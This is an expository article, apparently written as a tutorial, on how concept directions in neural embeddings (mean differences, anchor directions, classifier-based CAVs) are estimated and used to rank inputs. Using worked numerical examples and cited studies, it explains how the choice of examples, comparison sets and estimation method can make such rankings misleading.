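# Concept directions in neural embeddings: how projection-based explanations are built and where they mislead

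## Concept directions and the ranking of inputs

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal space that is meant to point towards a concept a person can name, such as "striped" or "female". Researchers estimate it from examples. They gather inputs that show the concept (the positive set) and others for contrast (the comparison set), run both through the network, and look for the direction in which the two groups differ. They can then measure where other inputs fall along that direction and sort them from least to most "striped". Such rankings serve as explanations. If zebras and pinstripe suits rank highest, this can be taken as evidence that the network represents stripes internally. The strength of that evidence depends on every step used to produce the ranking.

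### Embeddings and the arithmetic on them

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights that training has set, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list on. The list at a chosen layer is the input's *embedding* at that layer; much of the literature says "activations" instead. Choosing a layer cuts the network *f* in two:

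f(x) = g(φ(x))

Here φ turns the raw input *x* into an embedding of *d* numbers, and *g* computes the output from it. The same photograph has a different embedding at every layer, and the choice of layer matters. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space* that networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output. The value of *d* ranges from a handful in small models of patient records to several thousand in language models.

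Four operations on embeddings are enough for most of what follows.

- The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: u · v = u₁v₁ + … + u_d v_d. The length of a vector, written ‖u‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself.
- The *cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by both lengths, u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction) and ignores how long the vectors are.
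- The *mean embedding* of a set of inputs is the average of their embeddings, entry by entry.
- A *linear classifier* has a weight vector *w* and a constant *b*. It computes w · u + b and assigns the embedding *u* to one group if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative. The boundary between the groups is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, and *w* is perpendicular to it. Researchers who train such a classifier on a network's embeddings often call it a *probe*.

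### A worked example

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per photograph. Three photographs of striped things have the embeddings (4, 5), (5, 2) and (6, 5), and three other photographs have (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The mean embeddings of the two groups are (5, 4) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the *mean-difference direction*, v = (4, 3).

Two new photographs, A and B, lie at (3, 4) and (5, 0). Their *projection scores*, which are their dot products with *v*, are 4·3 + 3·4 = 24 and 4·5 + 3·0 = 20, so A ranks as more striped than B. (Strictly, the projection is the dot product divided by the length of *v*, but dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order.) A, B and *v* all have length 5, so the cosine similarities are 24/25 = 0.96 and 20/25 = 0.80, which give the same order. When the inputs differ in length, dot product and cosine similarity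 can rank them differently.

A linear classifier can also give a direction. Many lines separate the six original points. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, finds the line that leaves the widest gap between the groups. Here that line has weights proportional to (3, 1). Along that direction A scores 13 and B scores 15, so the ranking reverses.

| Photograph | Embedding | Score along (4, 3) | Score along (3, 1) |
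|---|---|---|---|
| striped | (4, 5) | 31 | 17 |
| striped | (5, 2) | 26 | 17 |
| striped | (6, 5) | 39 | 23 |
| other | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| other | (1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| other | (2, 2) | 14 | 8 |
| new, A | (3, 4) | 24 | 13 |
| new, B | (5, 0) | 20 | 15 |

Both directions rank every striped photograph above every unstriped one, so the six examples give no reason to prefer either direction. But the two directions rank the only two photographs whose order was in question differently.

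The table also hides a piece of arithmetic that matters a good deal later. Along (4, 3) the striped photographs average 32 and the others average 7. The gap of 25 is exactly the squared length of *v*, and this is no accident. For any two sets with means m₁ and m₂, setting v = m₁ − m₂ gives

v · m₁ − v · m₂ = v · v,

which is positive whenever the means differ at all. Someone could split a pile of photographs at random, compute the direction from one half to the other, and find that the first half scores higher on average. A gap between the very examples that produced the direction is therefore no evidence of anything. The scores that count are those of *held-out inputs*, which played no part in training the network or in estimating the direction.

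### From word embeddings to anchor directions

The idea that a direction can carry a meaning comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the text around it. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relationship between words tends to appear as a roughly constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to "queen". The pattern did not always hold. Using these offsets, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, GloVe, a later set of word embeddings, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger one.

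Soon after, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations by projecting their word embeddings onto the direction between "she" and "he". The embeddings had 300 dimensions and were trained on Google News articles. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist ranked nearest the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege nearest the "he" end. Crowd workers in the United States agreed that these biases matched common gender stereotypes.

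*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to any layer of a trained network, mostly for images. An analyst collects pictures of a concept (a few dozen from a search engine can be enough) and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. The concept doesn't have to be one of the labels the network learned, and the network doesn't have to be retrained. Kim and colleagues intended the CAV mainly for computing the TCAV score, which measures how often a small step along the vector raises a class's output.

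Kim and colleagues also sorted held-out pictures by cosine similarity to a CAV to check that it had captured the intended concept. Among pictures of stripes, the three closest to a "CEO" vector were pinstripes. Among pictures of neckties, the three closest to a "model women" vector all showed women. They suggest that the same sorting can expose biases in the example pictures, but here it is hard to tell a bias from the intended concept. The pinstripe result is equally consistent with a vector that has captured something about executives and one that has captured suits.

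The term *anchor direction* is more recent and comes from medical statistics. *A General Framework for Visualizing Embedding Spaces of Neural Survival Analysis Models* (Chen, 2023) deals with networks that predict how long a patient has until an event such as death or relapse. These networks output a probability distribution over time, while most visualization tools are designed for models that output a single number. Chen uses no classifier. An anchor direction is the mean embedding of a concept's examples, such as all the female patients, minus the mean of all embeddings. The examples can also be a cluster that an algorithm has found in the embeddings. In the worked example, the mean of all six points is (3, 2.5), so the anchor direction for "striped" is (2, 1.5), which points the same way as (4, 3) and is half as long. Chen subtracts the overall mean from each patient's embedding, scores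 the patient by the cosine similarity between the result and the anchor direction, and plots patients' clinical features and predicted survival against the score.

Pahde and colleagues later called the weight vector of a classifier a filter-CAV and the difference of means a pattern-CAV. Researchers who study language models often build a direction from pairs of opposites. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) averaged the differences within ten pairs of antonyms for each of 32 scales, such as soft–hard, in two Llama models whose embeddings have 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions. They projected 360 words onto each scale and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations are impressive for such a crude method, but they varied widely by concept, from just above 0.3 on the weakest scale to above 0.8 on the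 strongest.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods assume that concepts correspond to directions. This assumption is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, a phrase that Elhage, Hume and colleagues brought into wide use in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their version, each feature *i* of the input has its own direction Wᵢ, and the embedding is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature *i*. They stress that this "isn't a trivial claim". They support it with empirical examples, such as the gender direction in word embeddings, and with an argument about how networks work. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so a direction is a convenient format for later layers to read.

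Most people who rely on the hypothesis do not test it. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and found that a large share invoke it only to justify linear tools. They distinguish a strong version, which says that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, which says that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is one of the features it doesn't cover.

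Their remedy is to ask about one concept at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on named data. An example from their survey shows why. Researchers trained probes on a small language model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers tried first.

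Ranking inputs by their dot product with a concept direction also assumes that the dot product is meaningful. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training a language model does not single out one way of measuring angles and lengths in its final layer. In the worked example, suppose we multiply the first number of every embedding by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that number by 10. The network computes exactly what it did before, but A is now at (30, 4), B at (50, 0) and the mean-difference direction at (40, 3). A now scores 1,212 and B scores 2,000, which reverses their original order.

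The weights of a fixed classifier change differently. For the classifier to give the same answers after the stretch, its weights must change from (3, 1) to (0.3, 1), and A and B then score 13 and 15 as before. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from such differences that the hypothesis is a family of claims. A displacement between means and a set of classifier weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as a list of *d* numbers.

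### Three claims behind one ranking

When someone shows a ranking and says that the network "has" a concept, they could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

- **The ranking claim:** held-out examples of the concept score higher along the direction than other inputs do.
- **The encoding claim:** the embedding at that layer carries information about the concept itself.
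- **The use claim:** the network's output depends on that information.

The ranking claim is the easiest to check, since it requires only held-out inputs with known labels. It does not establish the encoding claim, because inputs that share a concept usually share other things as well. For example, a word can land near one end of a sports axis mostly because of gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that on an axis running from "softball" to "football", "receptionist" is among the occupations closest to softball, and by their measure gender accounts for 67% of that association. The share varies by word, and was about zero for "pitcher", the occupation closest to softball. A poor ranking does not rule out the encoding claim either, because the embedding can hold the concept well even when the direction is poorly estimated.

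Lee and colleagues give a testable definition for the encoding claim. A network linearly represents a concept at a layer if some linear function of the embedding predicts the concept's label with an average error below a stated tolerance, over a stated distribution of inputs. Studies with probes have tested many properties in roughly this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the peak of that work to 2016–2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) found that researchers interpret probe accuracy in different ways: as a sign of the embedding's quality, of how easily one can extract information from it, and sometimes of how the network performs its task.

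That last reading is the use claim, which even perfect accuracy would not establish. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic data that suggest networks encode properties incidentally, without needing them for the task. Testing for use requires an intervention that changes the embedding along the concept, leaves the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the output changes as it should. Chen writes of the anchor-direction plots that "No causal claims are made".

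A network can use a concept even where a probe finds almost no trace of it, so showing use does not establish encoding. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects and keep a separate embedding for each image patch. In the middle layers, swapping the embeddings of the patches showing the objects for others flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these patches' embeddings, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

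## Choosing the examples that define a concept

The word "striped" appears nowhere in the calculation of a concept direction. The calculation takes in two sets of embeddings, and the resulting vector points along whatever distinguishes them, including differences that the analyst never noticed. If an embedding is a sum of features, each with its own direction Wᵢ, as Elhage and colleagues assume, then the mean-difference direction is

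v = (a₁ − b₁)W₁ + (a₂ − b₂)W₂ + …

where aᵢ is the average strength of feature *i* in the positive set and bᵢ is its average in the comparison set. A feature drops out only if the two averages are equal. If the striped photographs happen to be brighter than the others, brightness enters the direction in proportion to the gap. A classifier direction weights the differences in another way, but it can draw on any of them.

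An analyst can choose the positive examples in different ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that one could define "curly" with a mix of hairstyles and texture images, which is a broader concept than curly hair. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that one can define a colour with either plain patches of it or objects that have it. In one example, they define "red" by the 100 images with the highest intensity in the red channel. They add that each of the network's classes should contribute the same number of images. Otherwise, a red set full of fire engines would give a direction that partly represents "fire engine".

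Even a well-chosen set of positive examples doesn't settle which concept is meant. A picture of a spotted, furry camel is an example of "spotted", "furry" and "camel". A negative example that is also spotted and furry but has a different shape leaves shape as the concept. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) gave vision-language models one positive example and a few negative ones, and asked them to pick out further examples. The models scored at most 0.58 when they had only the positive example or only the negative ones, and they improved only when they had both. These models don't compute a concept direction, so the study is just an analogy, but the same logic applies.

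### Four kinds of comparison set

Suppose a layer produces three numbers for each photograph of a fabric. The first is 1 if the fabric has stripes, the second is 1 if it has a pattern of any kind, and the third is 1 if it has dots. A striped fabric is then (1, 1, 0), a dotted one (0, 1, 1) and a plain one (0, 0, 0). Of the photographs, 10% show striped fabrics, 10% dotted and 80% plain. The positive set is always the striped fabrics, while the comparison set changes.

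| Striped fabrics compared with | Mean-difference direction | Striped scores | Dotted scores | Plain scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random sample (on average), or the whole collection | (0.9, 0.8, −0.1) | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| fabrics labelled "not striped" | (1, 0.89, −0.11) | 1.89 | 0.78 | 0 |
| fabrics labelled "no pattern" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dotted fabrics | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

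Striped fabrics score highest in every row, but the order of dotted and plain fabrics depends on the comparison. Dotted fabric scores higher than plain fabric in all rows but the last, because stripes differ from a mostly plain collection partly in having a pattern at all. The network in this example stores dots and stripes in separate numbers, but someone who read those scores as degrees of stripiness might conclude that it confuses the two.

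CAVs usually use random inputs as negative examples because nobody has to label them, but the direction then depends on which inputs the analyst draws. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) kept the network and the positive set fixed and redrew only the random inputs, and both the direction and the TCAV score changed. They warn that an analyst could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and a score of 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. The variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random inputs.

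**The whole population** is Chen's choice. The mean that an anchor direction subtracts, which Chen calls the centre of mass, includes the positives themselves. This looks like a flaw, but it is mostly harmless. Suppose a share *p* of the population shows the concept, and write m₊ for the mean of those inputs and m₋ for the mean of the rest. Then

m₊ − (p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋) = (1 − p)(m₊ − m₋),

so the anchor direction points exactly where the contrast with the rest points, and is only shorter. In the table the "whole collection" direction is 0.9 times the "not striped" direction. The argument requires the positives to be a fair sample of the population's own examples. Chen's definition also accepts examples that a user has gathered elsewhere, and then the anchor direction picks up any difference between the two sources as well.

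One of Chen's own plots shows that a concept direction can capture something other than its label. The network predicts survival times from images of handwritten digits. Each digit has an invented mean survival time, and the network is never given the digit labels. The images that score highest along the "digit 0" direction show 0s, 7s and 9s, the three digits with the longest survival times. In this embedding, 0s differ from the average digit mainly in their long survival times. Comparing 0s with only 7s and 9s would better test whether the network separates the shapes.

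**Inputs labelled as lacking the concept** keep examples of the concept out of the comparison set, provided the labels are right. But inputs can lack a concept in different ways. A fabric without stripes may be dotted or plain, and the table shows a different direction for each.

**Inputs that show a rival concept** give what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. They propose it for concepts that overlap, such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs are far from perpendicular. Whatever the rivals share cancels, as "any pattern" does in the last row of the table. But a middling score becomes ambiguous, because plain fabric scores 0 on the striped–dotted axis and so would a fabric with both stripes and dots. Kim and colleagues also contrast one concept with several rivals pooled together, such as stripes with dots and meshes. Pfau and colleagues make this their standard method, with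 100–300 images per concept. The meaning of "striped" then depends on which other textures the analyst includes.

*ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that relate to a concept, recommends comparison concepts whose mean embeddings have low cosine similarity to the target's, to keep look-alikes out of the comparison set. This gave consistently better results on its own measures of concept quality. It may well make the two sets easier to separate, but the resulting direction still includes everything the target shares with its look-alikes, which makes this approach a poor choice for a ranking that has to tell stripes from dots.

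### The melanoma experiment

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show what these choices do to a medical network. They further trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to recognize melanoma in the ISIC 2019 collection of skin photographs. It did this fairly well. Given one melanoma and one other lesion, it scored the melanoma higher about 91% of the time.

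The researchers took their concepts from a separate collection in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, marking streaks, for instance, as "regular", "irregular" or "absent". They also labelled three confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. These are properties of the photograph that a network might rely on instead of the lesion. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 classifiers, each against a different set of random images.

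The classifiers trained to tell medical concepts from random images were only 50–65% accurate on test images, where guessing gives 50%. Nicolson and colleagues then replaced the random images with ones in which the experts had labelled the concept "absent", and accuracy rose to 60–75%. The classifiers for the confounders reached 80–90%, which they attribute to the confounders being simple.

A direction means little if its classifier has low accuracy on new images, because the boundary then mostly reflects chance features of the images used to train it. A classifier with 70 positive examples and thousands of weights will always find some boundary, and Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen positive set yields a CAV. So even when the classifier fails on new images, the analyst still gets a vector with a clinical name that can rank every photograph.

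Random images that happen to show the concept can explain some of the low accuracy, but probably not all of it. Suppose a share *p* of the random images shows the concept. A perfect detector would get every positive right but be marked wrong on a share *p* of the random images, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each would be 1 − p/2. If 30% of the random images showed the concept, the ceiling would be 85%. A ceiling of 65% would require 70% of them to show it. For the rarer concepts, a likelier explanation is that the layer doesn't represent the concept along a single direction, or that 70 examples are too few to find that direction.

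The "absent" images improved accuracy but made the directions for some opposite concepts more similar to each other than to any other concept's direction, when one would expect them to be among the least similar. The direction for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the direction for irregular structures, and zero or below with all the others. Other opposed pairs often showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random comparison images. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the cause is that both concepts share one comparison set.

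The fabric example shows how this can happen. When striped and dotted are each compared with "no pattern", their directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the cosine similarity is 0.5 because both include "has a pattern". The similarity drops to about 0.32 when each is compared with the whole collection instead. Likewise, both vascular directions partly represent the presence of vascular structures. Contrasting regular with irregular structures directly would cancel that shared part. But their similarity is only 0.11, so the shared part can account for only a little of either direction.

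None of this was visible in the TCAV scores. Many of them agreed across layers and looked medically sensible, with atypical and irregular features pushing the output towards melanoma. The scores also looked much the same with either comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set of medical directions can produce meaningful scores. They are right not to be reassured by the plausible results, since analysts tend to accept such results without checking them.

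### High accuracy and the wrong concept

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier has learned the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object on the embeddings of a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they then collected images without the object that the classifier had wrongly accepted, such as pastures without horses, and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier. These second classifiers were trained without any images of the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers.

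The two directions also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". This is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because the mistakes were selected for scoring high along the original direction and both classifiers used the same comparison images, so some resemblance was built in. The accuracy result shows that much of what makes a "horse" direction succeed on ordinary photographs is present in images without horses.

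Testing accuracy on held-out inputs exposes a direction that represents nothing, but can easily miss one that represents features accompanying the concept rather than the concept itself. To detect that second error, the analyst has to change the examples.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

People easily overlook regularities in position when they assemble examples. A convolutional network, the most common type in this literature, keeps its embedding as a grid with *H* rows, *W* columns and *D* features at every position. To estimate a CAV, analysts usually flatten this grid into a single vector, so each feature gets a separate weight at each position.

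In the simplest case, an embedding has one stripe-detecting feature measured at two positions, left and right. If every positive example has stripes only on the left, the positive mean is (1, 0). Subtracting the mean of images without stripes, (0, 0), gives the direction (1, 0). This direction represents "stripes on the left", so a new photograph with stripes on the right, whose embedding is (0, 1), scores 0, the same as a photograph with no stripes. If half the examples had stripes on the left and half on the right, the direction would be (0.5, 0.5), and photographs with stripes on either side would score 0.5.

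Nicolson and colleagues check for this by folding the direction back into its grid and measuring how much weight it places at each position. The *spatial norm* at row *h* and column *w* is

S(h, w) = √(v(h, w, 1)² + v(h, w, 2)² + … + v(h, w, D)²).

They use the norm of a region's weights rather than the average because large positive and negative weights would cancel in an average and make an important region look empty. The norm shows which regions have large weights, but not whether a feature there raises or lowers the score.

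Where a concept appears in the positive examples can affect the direction estimated from them. Researchers tested this on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes whose positions they controlled. When all the red shapes in the positive set were on the left, the direction's norms were high on the left of the grid and close to zero elsewhere. Placing the shapes on the right reversed the pattern. In photographs of stripes, the researchers greyed out either the middle or the edges, and the norms were high where the stripes remained. When they left position unrestricted, each direction for "striped" still had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the random comparison set. The norms were even across the grid only when averaged over many directions. An analyst who estimates a direction only once can therefore get one that favours part of the picture, even with well-balanced positives.

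Some dependence on position is legitimate. In the melanoma experiment, the norms for medical concepts peaked in the centre, where the lesion is, and in earlier layers, the norms for dark corners peaked in the corners. The norms for dark borders, however, were high only along the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that their examples were biased and retrained with randomly flipped images. Accuracy improved for all the confounders, but the norms for dark borders barely changed, which suggests that the network itself treats the top border differently.

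Another remedy is to add up each feature over all positions before estimating the direction, so that no position can have its own weight. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their directions for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Summing over positions made this much less common and raised average accuracy from 0.83 to 0.85. But such a direction can no longer express a concept like "dark corners". Varying the examples, for instance by flipping or cropping them, is more flexible and also works for other kinds of data. For language models, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest varying spelling and capitalization.

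### Examples from a different dataset

Analysts usually take their examples from whichever public dataset has labels for the concept, and these datasets differ in systematic ways. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of how much the choice of dataset matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained one network, a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, with examples from two datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

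One study estimated a concept activation vector (CAV) for each of 32 fairly common concepts, once from ADE20k and once from Pascal. The CAVs worked well on their own datasets, where an image with the concept outscored one without it about 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Two analysts could each validate a "rock" direction on held-out images from their own dataset, even though the two directions would be almost unrelated.

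Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Part of the disagreement could also come from how the directions are estimated. When there are far more dimensions than examples, many very different directions separate the same two sets. A useful baseline would be the similarity between directions estimated from two halves of a single dataset. If that similarity is also low, the choice of dataset explains only part of the disagreement.

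The choice of examples also affects explanations that don't use CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a simpler method that predicts the network's output directly from the labels of objects in the picture. It explained "hockey arena" in terms of grandstands, goals and ice rinks when they used ADE20k, and in terms of playthings and roads when they used Pascal. They advise choosing examples whose distribution resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few labelled datasets are available. They also tested each method in only one setting, so their numbers may not hold for other networks.

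Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later tested how much concept directions depend on the background. They kept the objects in their test images but replaced the backgrounds with random ones that didn't contain the concept. Average accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, and summing over positions raised it only to 0.57. Some of the drop may have occurred because objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds look odd. However, directions trained to match the object's outline fell much less, from 0.63 to 0.59. The comparison is imperfect because these directions started with low accuracy, but it suggests that the background was the main cause. An analyst can run the same check on any concept with a visible outline. It is more informative than testing on another held-out sample from the original dataset, where objects still appear on their usual backgrounds, such as horses on grass.

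Deliberately changing the examples can also shift the result, so readers need to know both the concept examples and the comparison examples. Publications don't always describe them. Nicolson and colleagues modelled their melanoma experiment on an earlier skin-cancer study but could not tell from it what comparison images it had used.

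## Computing the direction from means or from a classifier

Two analysts who use the same network, layer and examples can get different directions if they compute them differently. In the six-photograph example, subtracting the means gave (4, 3) and a support vector machine gave (3, 1), and the two directions ranked the new photographs in opposite orders. The methods can produce very different vectors because a difference of means estimates how an embedding changes when the concept appears, while a classifier's weights give the combination of the embedding's numbers that best predicts whether the concept is present.

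### The formulas

Write m₊ for the mean embedding of the positive set, m₋ for that of the comparison set, and ū for the mean of all embeddings in a reference sample. The two directions based on averages are

mean-difference direction = m₊ − m₋
anchor direction = m₊ − ū

For an anchor direction based on a cluster, m₊ is the cluster's mean embedding. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters. Chen compares the survival times of every pair of clusters with a standard statistical test and stops adding clusters when many pairs no longer differ clearly. This rule, which Chen describes as a heuristic without a theory behind it, gave five clusters on a dataset of 8,873 severely ill hospital patients. An anchor direction points the same way as the mean difference when the positives represent their population fairly, so what follows about mean differences also applies to it.

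A classifier direction is the weight vector *w* of a trained linear classifier. Each positive example has the label *t* = 1, and each comparison example has the label *t* = −1. The classifier computes *z* = *w* · *u* + *b* for an embedding *u*, and training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimize the total loss. The common classifiers differ mainly in their loss functions.

| Classifier | Cost of one example | Consequence |
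|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | (t − z)² | Any output other than exactly 1 or −1 costs something, even on the correct side |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−tz)) | The cost keeps falling as an example moves further to the correct side, but never reaches zero |
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − tz) | The cost is zero once tz reaches 1, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side shape the weights |

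Each method usually adds a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small, and the analyst chooses λ. A fourth method, the lasso, combines the squared error with the penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which sets many weights to exactly zero.

These loss functions depend on the outputs *z*, not on whether *w* points in the direction the concept moves the embedding. Training therefore puts weight on any coordinate of the embedding that helps separate the two sets, including coordinates the concept doesn't affect.

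### Why classifiers lean away from noise

The reason is clearest in a case with an exact solution. Suppose the embeddings in each set follow a normal distribution around their own mean, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both sets. (The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each number in the embedding, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of numbers.) The variation within each set includes everything that differs among the examples apart from the concept, such as lighting or background. All of this variation is noise when finding the concept, even if it is meaningful for other purposes.

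Up to a constant, the logarithm of the density at *u* in a group with mean *m* is −½(u − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − m). Subtract the comparison group's expression from the positive group's. The term uᵀΣ⁻¹u appears in both and cancels, which leaves

log-odds of the concept = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋) · u + constant.

The ideal classifier is therefore linear, and its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋).

Linear discriminant analysis estimates the direction *w* from a sample by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the noise covariance. Under the assumptions of linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression approaches the same direction as the number of examples grows. Ridge regression with λ = 0 gives the discriminant direction exactly. Support vector machines have no such formula, but noise affects their weights in a similar way.

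The formula explains why the two methods disagree on the six photographs. Within the two groups, the second number has twice the variance of the first. Applying the formula to their pooled scatter gives a direction of (29, 8), or about (3.6, 1) after rescaling, which is much closer to the support vector machine's (3, 1) than to the mean difference (4, 3). The two methods agree when the noise has the same variance in every direction, because Σ⁻¹ then changes only the length of the vector.

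The penalty in ridge regression moves the direction between these extremes. For *n* examples with overall covariance Σ_all, the weights are proportional to

(Σ_all + (λ/n)I)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋),

where *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the identity dominates and the result approaches the mean difference. So two ridge directions from identical examples can differ just because the analysts chose different values of λ.

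### A case with correlated noise

Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each photograph, a stripe feature and a contrast feature. The stripe feature rises by 1 when the photograph has stripes, but it also rises with contrast. The contrast feature responds only to contrast. Unstriped photographs average (0, 0) and striped ones average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

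The inverse of the covariance matrix has 1/0.36 on the diagonal and −0.8/0.36 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives weights of about (2.78, −2.22), which are proportional to (1, −0.8). This direction is about 39 degrees from the mean difference. The negative weight, which has nothing to do with stripes, subtracts the contrast that has leaked into the stripe feature.

The subtraction makes the classifier a better detector. A simple measure of separation is the gap between the group means divided by the standard deviation within a group. Along (1, 0), both are 1, so the separation is 1. Along (1, −0.8), the gap is still 1, but the variance is

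1² + 0.8² − 2·0.8·0.8 = 0.36,

so the standard deviation is 0.6 and the separation is 1.67. Given one random striped photograph and one random unstriped one, the classifier direction puts the striped one higher about 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the mean difference.

Four photographs show where each direction fails.

| Photograph | Embedding | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −0.8) |
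|---|---|---|---|
| striped, slightly low contrast | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| unstriped, high contrast | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| striped, average contrast | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| unstriped, very low contrast | (0, −2) | 0 | 1.6 |

In the top pair, the mean difference ranks a plain photograph above a striped one because of its contrast, while the classifier orders them correctly. In the bottom pair, the classifier ranks a plain photograph above an ordinary striped one.

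The classifier ranks the bottom pair incorrectly, but its ranking is reasonable. An unstriped photograph with a contrast feature of −2 would typically have a stripe feature of about −1.6, so a value of 0 is surprisingly high, and stripes would usually explain it. If the groups are equally large, a photograph at (0, −2) is about 21 times as likely to be striped as unstriped, while one at (1, 0) is only about 4 times as likely. The classifier score therefore orders photographs correctly by the probability of stripes, but not by how much stripes contribute to the embedding. Lowering only the contrast feature by 1 raises the score by 0.8, nearly as much as adding stripes does.

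The classifier's advantage also requires the noise to stay the same. If new photographs come from a source where the two features are uncorrelated, the classifier's separation falls from 1.67 to 0.78, while the mean difference's separation stays at 1. Concept examples often do come from a different source than the inputs an analyst wants to rank, as the experiments of Ramaswamy and Lysnæs-Larsen showed.

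### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists described this problem before concept activation vectors existed. They often train classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, and look at the weights to find the brain regions involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that these weights can point to the wrong regions, and gave the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses them to decide where it is safe to cut.

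The paper's simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), equal in size even though channel 2 contains no brain signal. In another example, the average signal differs between two conditions only in channel 1, but the ideal weights are proportional to (1, 2). Channel 2 gets twice the weight although its own correlation with the condition is just 0.04. Including it raises the correlation from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92.

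Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors for a signal: the *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel, and the *extraction filter*, which describes how to combine the channels to recover the signal. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and a single weight does not show which purpose it serves. Even its sign does not show whether activity in that channel rises or falls with the signal.

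They also show how to convert a filter into a pattern. For one filter *w* and data *u* with covariance Σ_all,

pattern = Σ_all w / variance of (w · u).

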